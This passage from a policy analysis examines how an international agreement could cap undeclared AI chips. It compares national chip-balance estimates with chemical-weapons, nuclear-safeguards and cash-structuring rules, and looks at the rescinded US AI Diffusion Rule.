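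A state can also combine hidden chips with hidden work on declared chips. If it has 960,000 declared chips and inspectors cannot account for 1% of their computing time, the missing time is equivalent to 9,600 chips running full time. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for such combinations by setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. If the overall limit were 3,200 chips, the state could have 1,600 hidden chips, and inspectors would have to account for all but 0.17% of the computing time on declared chips. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to be too imprecise when small undeclared fractions matter.

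### Moving the chips later

The case for a ceiling holds even if scattered chips work poorly together over the internet, because their owners can move them to one site by lorry. The thousand caches of 16 H100s in the imaginary state amount to 2,000 eight-chip servers. Koopmanschap and Barten put a facility of 10,000 H100s at about 2,000 square metres and 10 megawatts, so all 16,000 chips would fit in a hall of about 3,200 square metres with 16 megawatts of power. Until the move, neither the caches nor the empty hall would exceed a site limit of 16.

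Once the chips arrived, the hall would exceed the site limit a thousandfold, but this would help inspectors only if they noticed in time to stop the run. The 16,000 chips would need less than a day for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 73 days for one of 10²⁶ and a year for one of 5 × 10²⁶. Inspectors would have almost no chance of stopping the shortest run. They would have a much better chance of stopping the longest, because satellite images reliably show facilities above about 10 megawatts if the owner doesn't try to hide them. The possibility that a state could later gather its hidden chips at one site is therefore a stronger argument for a ceiling when those chips could finish the prohibited run quickly.

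Baker and colleagues propose a check that would help against this. A verifier would confirm the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, so that nobody could assemble large numbers of them into a hidden cluster. But they also consider exempting users of small quantities. With that exemption, the chips in the thousand caches could fall outside the check until somebody moved them.

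### From a prohibited run to a ceiling

Once negotiators have agreed on the training run they want to prevent, they can calculate how many chips it would take. The formula for training time needs one more term, pooling efficiency, which is the fraction of their combined speed that separate groups of chips keep when they train one model together:

**chips = training FLOP ÷ (time × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × pooling efficiency)**

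A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. In 8-bit arithmetic and at 50% utilisation, one H100 does about 3.12 × 10²² FLOP in that time. With perfect pooling, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year therefore takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (3.12 × 10²²) ≈ 32 H100s

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3,200 chips, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 16,000. To prevent a run of either size, the ceiling on a state's total unaccounted chips would have to be below the number that run takes.

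The choice of training run affects the ceiling more than anything else in the formula. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which prohibit training runs above a set size. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. With the other assumptions unchanged, these limits give ceilings ranging from 32 to 32,000 chips.

| Run to prevent within a year | Perfect pooling | 50% efficiency | 25% efficiency | 10% efficiency |
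|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 64 | 130 | 320 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 640 | 1,300 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 6,400 | 13,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 160,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 64,000 | 130,000 | 320,000 |

Scher and Thiergart suppose, as an illustration, that a training run over 20 sites costs 30% more than one at a single site. If the whole extra cost is chip time, pooling efficiency is about 77%, and the ceiling for 10²⁶ FLOP rises from 3,200 to 4,200 chips. They argue that a government intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford the extra cost.

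Experiments on low-communication training can show what efficiency is realistic, but it would be risky to raise a ceiling because the results were poor. Suppose negotiators assumed 10% efficiency and set the ceiling for 10²⁶ FLOP at 32,000 chips. If the owners moved those chips into one hall, they could finish the run in five weeks. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are deliberately pessimistic and assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with minimal losses. The same assumption is justified for a ceiling, even if training over long distances never works well, because the chips could be moved to one site.

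The one-year deadline is also a choice. If the parties wanted only to prevent runs shorter than a month, they could allow twelve times as many chips. If they worried about a government willing to train for two years, they would have to halve the ceiling.

### The national chip balance

An agency would estimate the number of undeclared chips from what should be in the country:

**undeclared chips = production + imports − exports − declared stock − certified destruction**

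The sum has to start with the first AI chips the country made or bought. Otherwise the agency also needs an estimate of the stock at the starting date.

In the imaginary state, suppliers had delivered one million chips. Suppose domestic factories made 200,000 of them and the rest were imported. The error ranges in the table are invented, and each is meant to contain the true number nine times out of ten.

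| Entry | Chips | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Production | +200,000 | ±4,000 |
| Imports | +800,000 | ±24,000 |
| Exports | −15,000 | ±3,000 |
| Declared stock | −960,000 | ±1,000 |
| Certified destruction | −9,000 | ±500 |
| Undeclared chips | 16,000 | ±24,500 |

The subtraction leaves a small number with a large error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 24,500 chips. If every entry were wrong in the direction that increased the gap, the total error would be 32,500. With independent errors, the state may have between zero and about 40,500 undeclared chips. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from a 3% error in the import records. Even if the agency knew every other entry exactly, the error would only shrink to ±24,000.

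Estimates based on public information are much less precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company reports, analysts' estimates and news articles, and most of its 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate. With that error, the 800,000 imports could be anything from 530,000 to 1.2 million. An agency with access to invoices and customs records should do better, but official records also conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give.

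Chips scrapped without a certificate cause a different kind of error, because they always make the gap look larger. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips from its totals. This matters little when estimating the world's fast-growing stock, but it could make a state appear to be over its ceiling. If 1% of a state's million chips failed each year and owners threw away a tenth of those without reporting it, the state would appear to gain 1,000 hidden chips a year.

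ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes such an estimate for China. It counts about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from abroad, 904,000 made by Chinese companies, and 452,000 smuggled, which together come to about 1.8 million. Its 90% range for smuggled chips is 193,500 to 1.35 million, while Epoch AI gives 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk also counts roughly 1.03 million that Chinese users can reach remotely in other countries, which brings the total to 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, arrived at almost the same total. This gives some support to the middle of the range, but the author would still be shocked if the figure proved accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

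The ChinaTalk estimate covers all of China's chips, since there are no treaty declarations to subtract. If China declared most of them, the error in the total would carry over to the estimate of undeclared chips. Even a ceiling of 16,000 would be less than 1% of the 1.8 million chips in the country.

Declarations would also need more detail than a total. A reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. This equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic but only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit, and the reader's comment does not specify the format. The register in Article V would avoid this ambiguity because it lists chips by type.

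Chips that Chinese users access abroad are a problem for a national ceiling because they would appear in the host countries' balances rather than China's. Ten friendly states could each keep 3,200 undeclared chips without exceeding a ceiling of 3,200, but together they would have 32,000. They could split a holding between countries just as an owner can split one between buildings. Preventing this would require a limit on groups of states, or on all the chips that one state controls at home and abroad.

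### Ceilings smaller than the error

The main objection to a national ceiling is that nobody could tell whether a state had complied with it. The next table shows how often the estimate, with its error of ±24,500, would wrongly put a state with no undeclared chips above each ceiling, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true number.

| Run to prevent | Ceiling | Share of one million deliveries | Chance of a false alarm |
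|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 0.003% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 0.03% | 49% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 3.2% | 2% |

With a ceiling of 32, the agency's judgment would be little better than chance. With a ceiling of 3,200, it would accuse an innocent state about two times in five. Only the ceilings for the largest runs are high enough for the estimate to be very useful.

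The agency could avoid most false accusations by declaring a breach only when the whole error range was above the ceiling. With a ceiling of 16,000 chips, it would need an estimate above 40,500. But a government that had 40,500 hidden chips would avoid a breach finding about half the time, and with perfect pooling it could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five months.

A very low ceiling also conflicts with exemptions for small owners. Two laboratories with 16 undeclared chips each would use up the national allowance of 32. Negotiators who wanted such a ceiling would have to register almost every AI chip in the country, an approach Scher and colleagues decided against.

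### A reason to ask questions

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that an estimate can be useful without proving a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence with increasingly burdensome steps: asking for clarification, investigating a particular point, demanding more intrusive checks, calling for some clusters to pause and finally imposing partial penalties. An estimate above the ceiling could justify the early steps, which do little harm to an innocent state.

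In the imaginary state, the agency might ask about the 16,000 missing chips and learn that 7,000 had passed through a bankrupt reseller. If the government found the buyers and declared the chips, the gap would fall to 9,000. If the investigation also reduced the error in the import records from 24,000 chips to 4,000, the combined error would fall from 24,500 to 6,500. A state with no undeclared chips would then almost never appear to exceed a ceiling of 16,000, but it would still appear to exceed one of 3,200 about a fifth of the time.

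This reply is weaker for the lowest ceilings. If half of all estimates for innocent states exceed the ceiling, an alarm contains almost no information, and the agency would question many innocent states. It could ask questions only when the estimate passed a higher number, such as 24,500, so that only one innocent state in twenty was questioned. But a state with 10,000 hidden chips, about three times a ceiling of 3,200, would then be questioned only about one time in six. Repeating the estimate every year would not help much, because most of the error would come from the same old records.

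Another reply is that records will improve, especially for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could already track new chips reliably from factory to data centre, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If no new chips escaped, the agency would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began. With serial numbers, it could also match chips one by one instead of subtracting one large total from another. Any gap would then be a list of particular chips, and inspectors could question the last known buyer of each.

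Better tracking would not remove the uncertainty about chips sold before it started. If the imaginary state bought another two million chips and the agency tracked every one, the error would be a smaller share of the total but would still be 24,500 chips. It would fall only as the old chips wore out or were found. Epoch AI thinks NVIDIA's AI chips typically last between three and six years, so most of the unrecorded stock might be gone within about six years of the agreement. Chips kept switched off in storage could last longer, and a government planning to assemble a hidden cluster would want those chips.

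## How chemical and nuclear treaties combine both kinds of limit

An agreement on AI chips could set limits for both individual sites and whole countries, as two older arms-control regimes do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and regulates the chemicals people could use to make them. Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons. Laboratories and factories have lawful uses for small amounts of these materials, so both sets of drafters had to decide how much could stay in places that inspectors seldom or never visit.

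### One tonne for a whole country

The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that states have developed or used as weapons and that have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

The treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the rules on quantities. A state may have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year, whether it makes them, receives them from another state or takes them from old weapons stocks.

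The Annex also limits where a state can make these chemicals. Most production has to take place at one "single small-scale facility", where each reaction vessel may hold at most 100 litres and all vessels above 5 litres may together hold at most 500 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Further facilities may make up to 10 kg a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for these purposes do not have to be declared or inspected.

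The exemption for laboratories is very small compared with the ceiling. A thousand exempt laboratories could make less than 100 kg a year in total, and it would take more than 10,000 to reach the one-tonne ceiling. A hundred facilities making 10 kg each would also reach it, but the government has to approve and declare every one of them, and inspectors visit them. India had only two declared Schedule 1 facilities in 2023, according to its national authority for the Convention, the NACWC. Inspectors can therefore check the ceiling by adding up a few measured amounts, whereas an agency calculating a national chip balance would have to subtract one large, uncertain number from another.

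This works only for what states declare, since the total would not include a secret sarin plant. The one-tonne ceiling also differs from a national ceiling on chips because it covers a state's whole stock, including what inspectors have seen and measured, while the chip ceiling would cover only the undeclared part.

### Thresholds for plants and totals for countries

Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals have no ceiling. Part VII of the Annex, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the annual amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals above which a state must declare a plant site and admit inspectors. Part VIII, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, does the same for Schedule 3. States must also report national totals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, explains the thresholds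 for these totals in its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

| Chemicals | National ceiling | State reports national total above | State declares a site above | Inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 tonne | Reports by facility | 100 g (any amount for protective purposes) | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | None | 1 kg | 1 kg | 10 kg |
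| Schedule 2, other part A | None | 100 kg | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | None | 1 tonne | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | None | 30 tonnes (imports and exports) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A plant site is a group of plants in one place under one operational control. The British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance on Schedule 2 declarations adds together the output of all the plants on a site. If three plants make 50, 30 and 45 kg of a part A chemical, the total is 125 kg and the owner has to declare all three. If they make 20, 25 and 15 kg, the total is 60 kg and the owner declares nothing. Under this definition of a site, three unrelated firms renting space in one data centre would have three sites, but Article II of the draft chip agreement would apparently count their chips together.

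The thresholds for national totals have the same values as those for sites, but the OPCW applies them to the sum for the whole country. Suppose eleven plant sites each use 95 kg of a part A chemical in a year. No site passes 100 kg, so the state does not have to declare any of them, but it does have to report their combined 1,045 kg. Other governments could compare this total with the declared sites and see that about a tonne was used at undeclared ones. They would not know where those sites were, and the amount would not break any rule.

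The comparison depends on the accuracy of the state's data. OPCW's guidelines do not specify how governments should collect the figures, and practice differs. British organisations report each site separately for the national total, according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance on national data. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, undeclared facilities report only their imports and exports. What they make and use themselves is apparently not counted in the US total, so eleven such sites might not appear in it at all. For Schedule 3 production, the parties had not yet agreed any guidelines for national totals, according to the 2022 handbook.

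Trade figures are another weakness. The exports one state reports often do not match the imports the other state reports, which OPCW calls a long-standing problem. The causes it lists include weak national laws and traders or customs officers who do not know the rules. In 2008, 11 years after the Convention took effect, the parties adopted voluntary definitions of import and export to reduce the mismatches. A chip agreement would need such definitions from the start, because chips often pass through several countries before reaching their users.

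### Why only Schedule 1 has a ceiling

The Annex does not explain why the other schedules have no ceiling, but the reason may be the quantities that industry needs. Very few people need sarin, so a state can accept a limit of one tonne without harming its industry. For Schedule 3, the forms on which states declare a plant site's output go up to "above 100,000 tonnes". Any ceiling that let such plants stay open would be too high to prevent a chemical arsenal. The drafters instead required states to provide information about these chemicals and accept inspections to check it.

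Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and a broad class of "other chemical production facilities" are sparse. The two groups share an annual limit in each state of three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. India had 40 Schedule 3 sites and 602 of the other facilities in 2023, so at the maximum of 20 inspections a year, inspectors would need 32 years to visit every site once.

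AI chips are sold in a mass market, like Schedule 3 chemicals. If large training runs are as dangerous as supporters of a chip agreement believe, the chips also carry some of the danger of Schedule 1 chemicals. The Convention has no category for a product that is both widely sold and highly dangerous, but nuclear safeguards cover one in uranium, which power stations use by the tonne, although a weapon needs only a few kilograms of the right kind.

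### The significant quantity

The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they differ from a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

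Any diversion of nuclear material to a weapon breaks a state's agreement, even if the amount is below the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The significant quantity is how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the standard text for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, gives the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities.

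A chip agreement could make the same separation. In the previous section's calculation, about 3,200 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year if they pooled perfectly. A national ceiling set at that number would let a state keep almost 3,200 hidden chips. If the number were instead a significant quantity, it would only set the size of the gap that inspectors must be able to find, and every deliberately hidden chip outside the agreed exemptions would still be a violation. The definition of a significant quantity also supports assuming perfect pooling, because it is based on what cannot be excluded, which is usually more than what is likely.

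INFCIRC/153 also lets the IAEA's Board of Governors act without proof that a state has built or even started a weapon. The IAEA's technical conclusion gives the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area and the limits of accuracy. If the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, it may report the matter to the UN Security Council, after giving the state a reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. A similar clause for chips would let the parties respond when the error range was too wide to show either a breach or compliance.

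### One kilogram of exempt material

Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 is the closest existing counterpart to a national ceiling on undeclared chips. It lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, but limits the total exempted across the state. The table compares that limit with the significant quantity.

| Material | Most that a state can have exempted | Share of a significant quantity |
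|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1/8 |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 1 kg | 1/25 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 |

Plutonium and enriched uranium share a single allowance of one kilogram, so a state that has used it for plutonium has nothing left for uranium. For uranium between its natural level and 20%, a formula reduces the weight that counts. The IAEA multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so 80 kg of uranium enriched to 5% counts as:

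80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1 kg

The allowance is strict for material close to weapons use, but a state can have a whole significant quantity of natural uranium exempted, which needs long processing. Article 37 of the IAEA's model agreement contains the same limits.

Ten laboratories with 100 g of plutonium each would use up a state's allowance. An eleventh would have to accept safeguards even if it held only a few grams, unless another exemption applied. Paragraph 36 lists a few exemptions that have no national limit, including one for gram quantities in instrument sensors.

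The IAEA can enforce the national limit because the state has to request each exemption, which lets the agency keep a running total. States that have also accepted the additional protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, must report the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted under paragraph 37. This material is exempt from routine inspection but still recorded. Article V of the draft chip agreement exempts small holdings from both inspection and record-keeping, so nobody would have the records needed to calculate a national total.

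If a state wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, the IAEA must apply safeguards to the exempt material again. A chip agreement could have the same rule for an owner who moved 16 exempt chips into a declared data centre. The rule would not help against a secret data centre, because its operators would not ask the agency for permission.

### Small diversions from several plants

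Inspectors who check one plant at a time can miss a diversion spread over many. Under criteria the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, the inspectors' goal for each facility was to be able to conclude that nobody had diverted one significant quantity or more from it during an accounting period. If a state took 1 kg of plutonium from each of eight plants, it would have enough for a possible weapon, although the inspectors could have met their goal at all eight.

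The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for taking small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. The definition does not mention adding amounts across plants, but several of the agency's methods make that possible. Under INFCIRC/153, it may combine the accounts of distinct sites into one. It can also use a single plan for all material of a given type in a state. And it watches for a state borrowing material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection, which inspectors could defeat by checking both plants at once.

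The IAEA has also looked beyond individual plants since the 1990s and considered each state as a whole. It made this change after undeclared material and activities came to light outside declared plants in some states that had agreed to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Its analysts now map the plausible paths by which a state could acquire one significant quantity, and inspectors direct their work at the steps on those paths. One example in the glossary starts with spent fuel from a declared plant, continues with secret processing at another declared plant, and ends at an undeclared location. The definition of a path does not require all the material to come from one source, so eight plants losing 1 kg each could be part of one. However, the plan for each state is internal, so outsiders cannot tell how much effort inspectors give to this possibility.

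The same weakness could arise in a chip agreement that relied on declared data centres. Suppose the significant quantity was 3,200 chips and inspectors treated any smaller loss at a single site as minor. A state with 200 large data centres could take 16 chips from each, report them as lost, and have 3,200. An inspector at one site would see a loss that might be a clerical error, so someone would have to add up the losses across the whole state to detect the diversion.

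### The thousand caches under each treaty

To compare these models, take 3,200 H100s as the dangerous amount and apply each treaty's proportions to the thousand caches of 16.

Under the Schedule 1 model, 3,200 chips correspond to the one-tonne ceiling. A cache of 16 chips is then equivalent to 5 kg, which is 50 times the exemption for laboratories, so its owner would need the government's approval and inspectors would visit. The exemption would cover less than a third of one chip. All the caches together would be equivalent to five tonnes, or five times the ceiling. Applied literally, the ceiling would also apply to the imaginary state's 960,000 declared chips, which are 300 times the limit. No country with an AI industry could therefore accept a Schedule 1 ceiling on its whole stock.

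Under the model of Schedules 2 and 3, with a site threshold of 16, none of the owners would have to declare a cache. The government would report a national total of 976,000 chips, of which 960,000 were at declared sites. Everyone would learn that the other 16,000 were elsewhere, if the owners had told the government about them.

Under the nuclear exemption, a state could have 400 chips exempted, or 25 caches, if negotiators chose the one-eighth proportion that applies to plutonium. If they chose the one-twenty-fifth that applies to highly enriched uranium, it could have 128 chips exempted, or eight caches.

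| Model | Limit in chips | Result for 1,000 caches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 3,200 in total, almost no exemption | Breach; every cache needs approval and inspection |
| Schedules 2 and 3 | 16 per site, no national limit | No breach; the state reports 16,000 chips at unnamed sites |
| Exemption, plutonium proportion | 400 exempt in the state | 25 caches exempt, 975 under safeguards |
| Exemption, uranium proportion | 128 exempt in the state | 8 caches exempt, 992 under safeguards |

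The nuclear exemption suits chips best, because it limits small holdings without limiting industry. Its main drawback is that small owners would have to register, a requirement Scher and colleagues decided against. Filling in a form each year would be a minor burden for owners of such expensive equipment. Inspections would be a larger burden, and at these proportions most of the thousand owners would face them or have to move their chips to a monitored hall. Negotiators could reduce this burden by exempting a larger share, as the IAEA does for natural uranium. If a whole significant quantity were exempt, 200 caches would be free of inspection.

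Registration would also make chance discoveries more useful. With only a per-site limit, an inspector who comes across 16 chips in a hospital basement has found a legal holding. If every small holding must be registered, the inspector can check the register, and an unregistered cache is a violation whatever the national total is.

### Where chips differ from chemicals and plutonium

Someone who wants to use scattered sarin as a weapon has to collect it, and 8 kg of plutonium has to end up in one device. Collecting the material gives others a chance to notice. For example, when one state sends Schedule 1 chemicals to another, both normally have to notify OPCW at least 30 days in advance. Chips may be able to work together over a network without anyone moving them. If they can do this well, exempting small sites is riskier for chips than for chemicals, which strengthens the case for limiting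 the state's total.

In another respect, small holdings of chips are safer than small holdings of chemical weapons. A laboratory with 100 g of nerve agent has enough to kill many people, but the owner of a single cache of chips would need two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The chemical exemption accepts some danger at each site, whereas chip caches are dangerous mostly when there are many of them.

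Nuclear inspectors also have more time, because nuclear material must be converted before it can be used in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, one to three months if the plutonium was still in used fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. It uses these estimates to decide how often to inspect. Chips need no such conversion. If an owner gathered the thousand caches in one hall, monthly inspections would be too infrequent to catch a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take less than a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about as long as converting the plutonium in used fuel.

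Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole numbers and carry serial numbers, whereas errors in weighing and sampling plutonium at large plants can hide a small loss. Inspectors who compared serial numbers would catch a state that borrowed chips from one data centre to fill a gap in another. They would still have to test some chips, since an owner could put a false label on a broken one, much as a state might replace nuclear fuel with dummy assemblies. The accounts would also have to be more exact than those for chemicals. The OPCW has states round quantities to three significant figures, and rounding 976,000 chips this way could conceal up to 500, or 31 caches.

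Finally, plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, while AI chips wear out within several years, and owners of old caches would fall behind competitors with newer hardware even sooner. But a working H100 can complete 10²⁴ FLOP as quickly in its fifth year as in its first, and better training methods may let its owner build a more capable model with the same computation. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little by comparison. A chip agreement would therefore need a way to lower its limits. INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA's Board to raise the exemption limits in paragraph 37, but does not mention lowering them.

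## The case for rules against splitting

Negotiators could keep a limit of 16 chips per site and close its main loophole without estimating how many chips a country has hidden. Each government would add together the chips at all the sites that one person or organisation controls, and would make it an offence to divide a holding to stay under the limit. US law on cash payments already works this way. Customers have been splitting deposits to avoid its $10,000 threshold for decades, so there is a long record of what such rules achieve and what burdens they impose.

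### How banks add up deposits

A US bank must report to the Treasury when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. Someone with $18,000 might make two deposits of $9,000 instead, so the regulations tell the bank when to treat several transactions as one. Under FindLaw's *Aggregation*, the bank must do this if it knows that the transactions are by or for the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. eCFR's *Aggregation*, the government's online copy of the regulation, counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, so splitting the deposits between branches doesn't avoid the rule.

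Sellers of goods have a similar duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires a car dealer who receives more than $10,000 in cash to report it and to count related payments together.

A bank only has to add up the transactions it knows about. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports. Its *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* describes a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of a money-transfer firm on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the firm knew about both, so the wording of the rule suggests that they count as a single transaction of $14,000. If the customer had used two unrelated firms, each would have known about only one payment and would not have had to combine them.

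Dividing a transaction to evade the reporting rules is a separate offence called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids causing a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the rules. A customer can commit the offence at two banks even if both have obeyed the law. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the customer was also breaking another US law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity worth over $100,000 in a year.

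Banks also help detect structuring. If a bank suspects that a customer is splitting deposits that total $5,000 or more, it must file a suspicious-activity report, even if the total is less than $10,000.

### Ratzlaf and the problem of intent

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the staff told him that they would have to report the payment, he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from different local banks. A jury convicted him of structuring, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The law at the time punished only those who broke it "willfully", which the majority took to mean that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was a crime, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them.

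Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors still have to prove that a defendant knew about the reporting rule and split the money to evade it, but ignorance of the law against structuring is no longer a defence.

The easier standard also caught people whose money was lawful. Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, kept her deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her that larger ones meant extra paperwork for the bank. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized about $33,000 from her account without charging her with a crime, and returned it only after newspapers covered the case. In 2017 the inspector general who audits the IRS reported that the money came from a legal source in about 91% of a sample of structuring seizures. In 2019 Congress limited the agency's structuring seizures to cases where the money comes from an illegal source or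 the owner was hiding another crime.

A chip register would produce far fewer reports than the cash-reporting system does, so the number of reports is a poor argument against it. Financial institutions filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. If all the roughly 20 million AI chips counted so far had left the factory in eight-chip servers, and each server had needed its own report, the total would be about 2.5 million, less than two months' worth of cash reports.

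### What the draft agreement forbids

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues already takes part of this approach by banning the breakup of large clusters. The ban works best against an owner who starts with a large cluster. A company that has 160 H100s in one hall when the agreement begins and moves them to ten offices has broken up a cluster, but a company that buys 16 for each office from the start has not. Under Article II, the second company's chips would count together only if the offices used them for the same work or had fast enough links. Counting chips by owner would close this gap. The company's 160 chips would count together wherever they were, and inspectors would not have to find out what it was doing with them.

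The clause on breaking up clusters also raises the question of intent. Suppose the company sells the 160 chips in ten lots of 16 to unrelated buyers during the 120-day period for governments to consolidate large clusters. It may have needed the money, or it may have wanted to keep the chips out of a monitored hall, and the invoices would look the same either way. The parties could avoid the need to prove a motive by choosing a reference date, such as the day they sign the agreement. Chips that formed a cluster on that date would have to go to a declared facility, whoever bought them afterwards.

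### The small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has already written a rule that adds up AI chips by buyer, although it never enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with an exemption for small orders to most of them. A buyer could receive chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year without a licence, according to the Federal Register. The rule scored chips in the same way as Article II, which gives an H100 a score of 15,824, so the limit in H100s was:

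26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700

The limit covered shipments from all exporters together. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the Commerce Department within 30 days. Exporters also had to notify the department of shipments of more than about 200 H100s. The department could therefore have added up one buyer's orders from several sellers, which a bank cannot do for a customer who also uses another bank.

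The rule also addressed subsidiaries. In the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the buyer is the "ultimate parent entity", so a company with 50 subsidiaries would have had one allowance instead of 50. The exemption did not cover chips sold through a distributor or resold within a country.

The exemption has three weaknesses as a model for a treaty. The allowance reset each January, so a buyer could take 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. It also didn't limit the combined imports of unrelated buyers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the rule's basic allocation for a whole country as roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, but that allocation counted only licensed chips, so thirty buyers using the exemption could together import more. Finally, the exemption was far too large for the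 purpose of the Scher draft. At the speed and utilisation used for the other examples, 1,700 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. The department could accept a higher limit because it was trying to slow the spread of clusters for the most advanced models.

Nobody knows how well the exemption would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department had still not formally repealed the rule when Baker McKenzie published *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, on the later export rules for China. In early 2026 the department withdrew a draft replacement whose lowest tier covered shipments of up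 to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*).

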